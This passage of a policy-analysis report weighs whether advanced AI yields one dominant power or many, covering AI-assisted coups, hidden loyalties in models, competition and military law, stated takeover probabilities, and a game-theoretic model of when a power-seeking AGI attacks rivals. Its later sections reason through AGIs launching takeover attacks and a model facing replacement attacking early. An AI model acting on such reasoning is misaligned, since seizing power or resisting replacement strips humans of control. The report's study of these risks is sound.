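One objection is that the AI might not stay loyal to the plotter. A commenter on the report noted that a successful coup requires systems that can take over a country and will then hand power to the plotter. The commenter also thought an attempt would make it easier for badly aligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotter would have to trust them and could not easily use people to watch them. This makes a successful human dictatorship less likely, but everyone else could still lose power to the AI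 systems.

Others expect resistance, because almost everyone would lose from an extreme concentration of power, including many of today's elites and people at AI companies behind the leader. Hadshar answers that a very fast takeoff could leave institutions too little time to respond, and that AI might already have replaced many of the journalists, judges and civil servants who would normally resist. Her first point depends on how quickly AI improves and governments adopt it. If armies take as long to adopt AI as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of safety-critical organizations, plotters will need human soldiers for many years. But they would not have to automate a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stayed out of the way.

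Copies of one model do not decide independently as soldiers do, so either nearly all of them would obey an illegal order or nearly all would refuse. If they would refuse, they could even make a coup harder. Davidson and his coauthors want developers to train government and military AI to follow the law rather than a particular leader, and to let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's models would not affect every system. Hadshar warns, though, that people in power might remove such safeguards when they became inconvenient.

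A coup in one country would not make the world unipolar. If each of five great powers had a coup, there would still be five powers, but perhaps only one person would be in charge of each.

### Owners who no longer direct anything

The number of human principals could also fall to zero, even with many AI systems and many owners. In the gradual disempowerment and Production Web scenarios, people may still own the systems but no longer direct them.

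Such a world would still be multipolar by Bostrom's definition, since no single agent would control it. So anyone who hopes a multipolar world will leave people in charge needs a separate argument that owners will be able to understand and overrule their systems.

### What keeps principals many

Armed states are the strongest obstacle to one person or group taking charge of the whole world. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and whoever controlled the best AI in one of them would still have to deal with the other eight. This helps keep power divided among states, but it does little to stop power within each state from passing to fewer people.

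Open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw, help spread control at a smaller scale, though they are months behind the best closed models. Customers who can switch suppliers also limit what a developer can demand, but that pressure disappears if one developer gets far ahead, and it doesn't apply to a developer that keeps its best model for itself.

Laws in the United States, the European Union and China do more to protect competition between companies than to prevent a seizure of power. The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors, but allows it to win one with a better product. A laboratory that pulled ahead because its AI sped up its research would not have broken this law. Antitrust cases are also slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and won in August 2024, but the court did not decide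 on remedies until September 2025, when it barred, among other things, exclusive deals to distribute Google's search engine and its Gemini app. If AI capability doubled every six months, a leader would become about 900 times as capable in the nearly five years between the lawsuit and the remedies.

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the US Army to enforce domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it. But the act depends on officers who refuse illegal orders and officials who prosecute violations, and AI might replace both. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, is more directly useful against hidden loyalties because it protects some large developers' employees when they report catastrophic risks. The law also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

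EU law allows companies to hold a dominant position but forbids them to abuse it. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to let customers move to a competitor. The EU also funds "AI factories," centers built around public supercomputers that startups and researchers can use. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. But the act exempts AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover the systems that would matter most in a coup.

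China has many AI systems and many owners under one power. Its Anti-Monopoly Law, as amended in 2022, forbids companies to use data, algorithms or technology to monopolize a market, which may help keep many AI developers in business. But these developers are not separate powers, because the Communist Party commands the armed forces and a 2017 law requires all organizations to support the state's intelligence work.

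Policies on computing power can spread control of AI or concentrate it. Public clusters give more people the means to train and run models, though they are small compared with the leading companies' data centers. American controls on chip exports make it harder for other countries to become leading AI powers. None of the American, European or Chinese laws described here limits how much of the world's computing power one company may own.

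### Whether many principals are safer

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that favors more work on decentralized AI, lists several dangers of having a single principal. The principal's values could become permanent, even if most people rejected them. The position would attract ruthless people, and one accident, theft or deception could affect the whole world. Rival states might attack before anyone secured such control. Because this last danger comes from the attempt to gain control, it is a reason not to race for it even if a well-run world government would be safe.

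The essay also argues that many organizations would test AI systems more thoroughly than one would. The studies of shared errors weaken this argument somewhat, because testers may miss the same faults if they all rely on similar models. The benefit is greater if the testers use different methods or employ people with different motives.

One argument against having many principals is that the more of them have dangerous technology, the more likely it is that at least one will misuse it. If each principal had an independent 1% chance per year of using AI for a catastrophic attack, the yearly risk would be about 3% with three principals and 39% with 50. Some people therefore argue that a single power should disarm everyone else, or at least control who may use the most capable systems. Many principals could also race each other, cut back on safety, or fail to agree on rules that would benefit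 them all.

How serious these dangers are depends largely on whether defense is easier than attack. Having many principals provides protection if the others can stop an attack or survive it, but each additional principal adds to the risk if one successful attack could kill most people. The 1% figure also leaves out changes in the chance of an attack. A principal who expects rivals to retaliate may be less likely to attack, and one who fears a rival's takeover may be more likely to.

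*Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that AI could help many principals cooperate. Personal AI assistants could find deals, negotiate terms and check that everyone keeps to them. If the parties could read the code of each other's assistants, they might trust promises that would not be credible coming from people. This might work for trade between companies, but as Davidson described, rival states would not want to let each other inspect their AI.

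Measures against coups can also conflict with measures against dangerous weapons. Giving more people access to the strongest models makes it harder for a small group to have capabilities that nobody else can match, but it also gives more people the means to build weapons. One compromise would be to share those models only with a limited number of independent bodies, such as courts, legislatures, safety institutes and competing companies. A would-be dictator would then face opponents with equally good AI, while most people who might want to build a weapon would still lack access. This would work only if the bodies stayed independent of each other and their models didn't share a hidden loyalty.

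## What probabilities these positions imply

Writers on advanced AI often give probabilities, but the best-known figures are for catastrophes. Readers can infer little from these figures about how many powers will share the world, because a person can think a particular catastrophe very unlikely and still expect a single winner.

### Stated odds and the events they describe

| Forecaster | Event | Stated chance |
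|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Yudkowsky is completely right, and a fast takeoff soon kills everyone | Less than 1% |
| Barnett | One or more AI systems suddenly take over and quickly kill everyone | Under 10% |
| Christiano | AI takes over, whether or not most people die | 22% |
| Kokotajlo, 2019 | One project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, even if progress resembles a much faster Industrial Revolution | At least 30% |
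| Bostrom, 2005 | Life from Earth eventually forms a singleton | More likely than not |

In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, the podcaster Richard Hanania asked Hanson how likely it was that Yudkowsky was completely right and "our heads will explode" in the near future. Hanson said less than 1%, and would not say whether it was also less than 0.1%. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, he put the probability of the whole foom scenario at much less than 1%.

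Neither figure implies a 99% chance of a multipolar world. In the scenario Hanson rejects, one system has to pull ahead of everyone, its goals have to change radically, and it has to destroy humanity. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that one system will dominate the world, and a 9% chance that such a system would then kill everyone. The chance of both is 0.9%, which is consistent with Hanson's figure despite the 10% chance of a single dominant AI. The other 99% also includes worlds in which a company wins slowly, one government absorbs its rivals, or all countries peacefully form a world state.

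Hanson's forecast, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, is mainly about growth. If past trends continue, he expects the world economy to enter a transition of roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months or faster. He also told Hanania that competition will replace people with artificial descendants whose values probably differ from ours, so his low figure doesn't mean he expects people to stay in charge.

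Christiano's figures are higher, but they also aren't broken down by how many AI systems would be involved. Fortune (2023) quotes him as giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die, and a chance of doom approaching 50% soon after AI reaches human level. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* presents his more detailed estimate of a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its prospects within ten years of building powerful AI. This consists of 22% for AI takeover, 9% for most people dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia. The 22% includes 15 points for takeovers by systems that people build themselves.

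Nobody can work out Christiano's odds of a multipolar world from these numbers. A takeover could leave one AI in control or many. In one of his failure stories, many influence-seeking systems take control during a crisis without a common plan. A permanent dystopia could also have one human ruler or several.

*If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* (Colbourn, 2023) asked optimists what they expected to happen, and Matthew Barnett gave his estimate in reply. He gave a higher chance to human extinction or loss of power from any cause, especially over very long periods. In the future he considered most likely, AI improves without any jump much larger than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and governments regulate it before it can take over. Competition then pushes people to automate almost every job, including management, until AI systems effectively control the world and most people live comfortably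 in retirement. This future contains many AI systems, but Barnett did not say how many powers would direct them. He also thought governments might take over the development of leading models, which could leave each country with a single developer.

Kokotajlo (2019) came closest to giving odds on a single winner. He gave a probability of at least 30% that a project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to, so his figure includes leaders that never use their power. He argued that a project can lead the world without innovating faster than everyone else combined. If its rivals make 90 discoveries a year and publish them all, while the project makes 10 and keeps them secret, the project can use all 100 and each rival can use only 90. Kokotajlo later wrote that he had found a big mistake in the argument, so his number deserves little weight.

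Drexler declines to give odds. "Predictions and odds are for spectators; participants weigh options," he writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He assumes a good outcome and works backward to what it would require. This method can show people what to prepare for, but it doesn't imply that the outcome is likely, because a plan can be worth preparing even if it has only a 5% chance of succeeding.

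Verbal forecasts are even harder to turn into numbers. Critch finds it particularly plausible that several AI powers would trade or fight, but that could mean 40% or 90%. Hubinger forecasts how similar advanced systems will be, and Bostrom says "eventually" without giving a date.

### A chain of conditions

A forecast of a lasting multipolar world requires three things to be true:

1. Several developers: when advanced AI arrives, at least two independent developers have systems of similar ability.
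2. No breakaway: none of them then gets far enough ahead to overpower the others.
3. No unification: the rivals do not merge, submit to one authority or conquer one another.

The probability that all three conditions hold is the product of their probabilities, provided each is estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold. With values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the product is 0.504, so someone can think each condition likely and still give the whole forecast only about a one in two chance.

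These values are illustrations, not estimates. The table varies one value at a time, over a range that roughly reflects how much people disagree about it.

| Condition | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| No breakaway | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| No unification | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The breakaway condition matters most here because its range is widest. Raising any one of the three values by 0.1 would raise the result by 0.06 to 0.07. Judging by recent test scores, it is quite likely that several developers will have comparable systems, so better evidence on this would change the forecast only a little.

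Disagreements about takeoff, such as Erdil's with Kokotajlo, mostly affect the probability of a breakaway. If a self-feeding burst of progress from AI software had a 50% chance and led to a breakaway half the time, the probability of no breakaway would be at most 75%.

Multiplying the conditions also leaves out other ways to reach the same outcome. A commenter in Colbourn's thread multiplied 99%, 65% and 70% to get a 45% chance that AI would turn out well, then pointed out that it might also turn out well if the problem proved harder but people invested more in solving it. The same applies to a multipolar world. If rivals caught up in a quarter of the cases in which one developer had advanced AI first, a third of the leaders that broke away never used their advantage, and all those worlds then stayed divided, the total would rise from about 0.50 to 0.62.

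### What each position supports

| Position | Condition it bears on | What it leaves unargued |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson on innovation | Supports several developers and no breakaway | Whether a state or treaty later unites them |
| Hanson on ems | Describes life if rival clans exist | Whether their competition lasts |
| Drexler | Supports no unification by conquest, if defenses come first | How many developers there are, and who runs the defenses |
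| Christiano on slow takeoff | Supports no breakaway | Whether the next-best systems belong to rivals |
| Erdil and Barnett | Support no breakaway, since a project needs suppliers and customers | How many AI suppliers survive, and what states do |
| Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues | Describe what may happen in a divided world | Why the world would be divided |
| Hubinger | Weakens no unification, if similar systems cooperate against their owners | Whether they would share goals |
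| Bostrom | Weakens no unification in the long run | When a singleton would form |

Hanson argues for the most consecutive steps in the chain, but his argument about innovation does little to rule out conquest or a treaty. Even if no company pulls ahead, two governments could still make the world unipolar by agreeing to put all their AI under one authority.

### The Polarity Problem

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a large part of the chain in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum. They ask how likely a unipolar outcome is once at least one AGI exists that plans strategically and seeks power. Anyone who agrees with Drexler that developers don't need such systems has to multiply the model's probability by the chance that somebody builds one anyway.

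It seems natural to expect the first such AGI to dominate if it gains power quickly compared with the delay before the second one appears. The model gives a different answer. It assumes that an attack permanently disables any rival without a defense, and that a completed defense always works. The first AGI therefore wins if:

attack time < lag + defense time

Attack time and defense time are how long an AGI needs to plan and carry out an attack or a defense. The lag is the time between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "takeoff" for the period in which a new AGI becomes free to act and able to plan an attack or defense. If the lag is 30 days and a defense takes 10, the second AGI is safe 40 days after the first finishes its takeoff, so the first AGI's attack succeeds only if it takes less than 40 days.

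The length of the takeoff doesn't appear in the formula because it delays both systems equally, whether it lasts a week or ten years. This assumes that both takeoffs last the same amount of time. If safety measures added 20 days to the second system's takeoff, they would help the first system as much as 20 more days of lag would.

The model's assumption that defense is all-or-nothing is a more serious weakness. A rival that has finished its defense is safe in the model, however far behind it is. Bostrom imagined a project with a six-month lead that needs nine months to reach the point where its AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The project would then have strong superintelligence three months before its rival's AI drives most of its own improvement. If a much more capable attacker can break through a finished defense, the speed and shape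 of a takeoff matter again, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge.

#### From time spans to odds

Nobody knows these time spans, so the model needs a probability for each. In one example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that the lag is probably months while attacks and defenses take days. They assign a combined probability of 92% to cases in which an attack takes less time than either the lag or the defense, and in those cases the first AGI must win. It might also win in the remaining 8%, so its overall probability of winning is at least 92%.

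The draft also describes each time span with a bell curve. It gives no units, so this report uses days for convenience. With an average lag of 15 days, an average defense time of 3 days and an average attack time of 30 days, the chance of a unipolar outcome is about 0.3%. If the average attack time falls to 20 days and nothing else changes, the chance rises to about 32%, and at 15 days it is about 75%. Developers can estimate the lag from test scores, but they have no comparable measurements of how long it takes to disable a rival AI permanently.

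Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally expect attacks to be quicker than defenses, citing research on computer security. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have time to find one at random. The defender has only a 1% chance of fixing the flaw that the attacker found. If each has time to find 99, the attacker will almost certainly find the one that the defender missed, but a defender who finds all 100 is safe. More resources can therefore help the defender more than the attacker. Since advanced AI would give both sides far more resources, evidence from small teams of human hackers may not apply.

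The lag is shorter when many developers compete, because someone is likely to be close behind the leader, and longer when progress comes in unpredictable jumps. If the lag is almost zero, as it was between the top American companies on public tests in 2026, the result depends on whether attacking takes less time than defending. An eight-month lag gives the leader at least eight months to attack.

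#### Whether the leader would attack

An AGI that can win may still decide not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, living alongside its rival at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If it values a failed attack at 55 instead, a chance of just over 11% is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect the leading AGI to attack unless failing would leave it much worse off, through harms such as retaliation or the loss of valuable trade.

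Uncertainty about who is ahead makes attacks less likely. An AGI that may be second risks leaving itself undefended while it prepares an attack, and the leader could then disable it. More rivals also make total victory harder. An attacker with an independent 90% chance against each of five rivals has only a 59% chance of defeating them all, and it may have to divide its resources among the five attacks.

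Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think multipolar outcomes would be safer for people. They suggest making failed attacks worse for the attacker, improving defenses and keeping each AGI unsure of its rank. They are less confident about encouraging more AGI projects, which would shorten the lag but also make it harder for people to find and disable dangerous systems, or to agree not to build them.

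### Whether a divided world lasts

Any probability given for the no-unification condition needs a time period. If the chance of unification is 2.2% a year, the world has an 80% chance of still being divided after ten years but only an 11% chance after a hundred. For the world to have an 80% chance of staying divided for a century, the chance of unification would have to stay near 0.2% a year.

#### Deterrence

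A balance of deterrence could keep the yearly risk low, since a state that might lose its cities has good reason not to attack. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who doubts that such a balance would hold. He thinks a lead of a few months could mean the difference between roughly human-level and substantially superhuman AI, and that the military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. If he is right, a later burst of progress could end a balance that had lasted for years.

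Rivals can steal the leader's models before a gap grows that large, and *Against racing to AGI* warns that they could also resort to sabotage and missile strikes. These threats make it harder for the leader to pull away, but they also make war more likely, and the winner might end up ruling everyone.

Drexler accepts that deterrence has kept nuclear powers from fighting each other, but calls it fragile because one failure could be catastrophic. In the Polarity Problem model, the strong defenses he prefers would make defense time much shorter than attack time, but would not prevent a peaceful union.

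*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states choosing whether to race to superintelligence. The result depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, how bad a catastrophe would be and how uncertain the technology is. Under some conditions, both states race even though they expect a race to end in ruin, because each fears the other moving first even more. Under other conditions, both would prefer a joint pause, and the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. A leader that would probably win may also pause on its own if it fears a catastrophe enough. A pause would preserve the division between the two states, but only while both had reason to continue the pause.

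#### Bargains and mergers

Fighting wastes resources, so rival AI systems might do better by making a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that they would make one, citing two conditions under which Fearon says war can be rational. Each side may have private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it, or the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep their promises. For example, a weaker AGI could give the leader half of its chips in exchange for peace, but the leader would then be better able to attack it the next day.

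The leader may have a reason to keep the deal if there is much to gain from trade. AI systems might also be able to make promises they cannot break, perhaps by jointly building a successor that will carry out the agreement. But if that successor holds final control and pursues a mixture of both sides' goals, it is a singleton by Bostrom's definition, and the multipolar world would have ended without a war. A trade agreement that leaves each side with its own forces would keep the world multipolar.

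AI systems' ability to make deals could raise or lower the probability of a world with many comparable systems. Moderately reliable promises could prevent one system from conquering the others, but perfectly reliable promises would make it easier for systems to merge.

#### Early attacks by systems that expect to lose

Even a weak AGI has a reason to act early, because if it waits, a rival may overtake it and be ready to attack. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of taking control now but expects stronger rivals to cut that to 5% within a year. If it values victory at 100, failure at 0 and waiting at 10, attacking now has an expected value of 20, twice that of waiting, so it should attack even though it will probably fail.

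A model whose developer plans to replace it next month could face the same choice if its successor will have different goals. But a system with modest goals, or one that accepts replacement, would have much less reason to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest limiting how much an AI can value total victory, which would make such a gamble less attractive.

A failed attack usually leaves the world multipolar, and it might warn people in time to strengthen their defenses. If they did not, the chance of an eventual success would grow with each attempt. Twenty attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of success, would give about a 64% chance that at least one succeeded.
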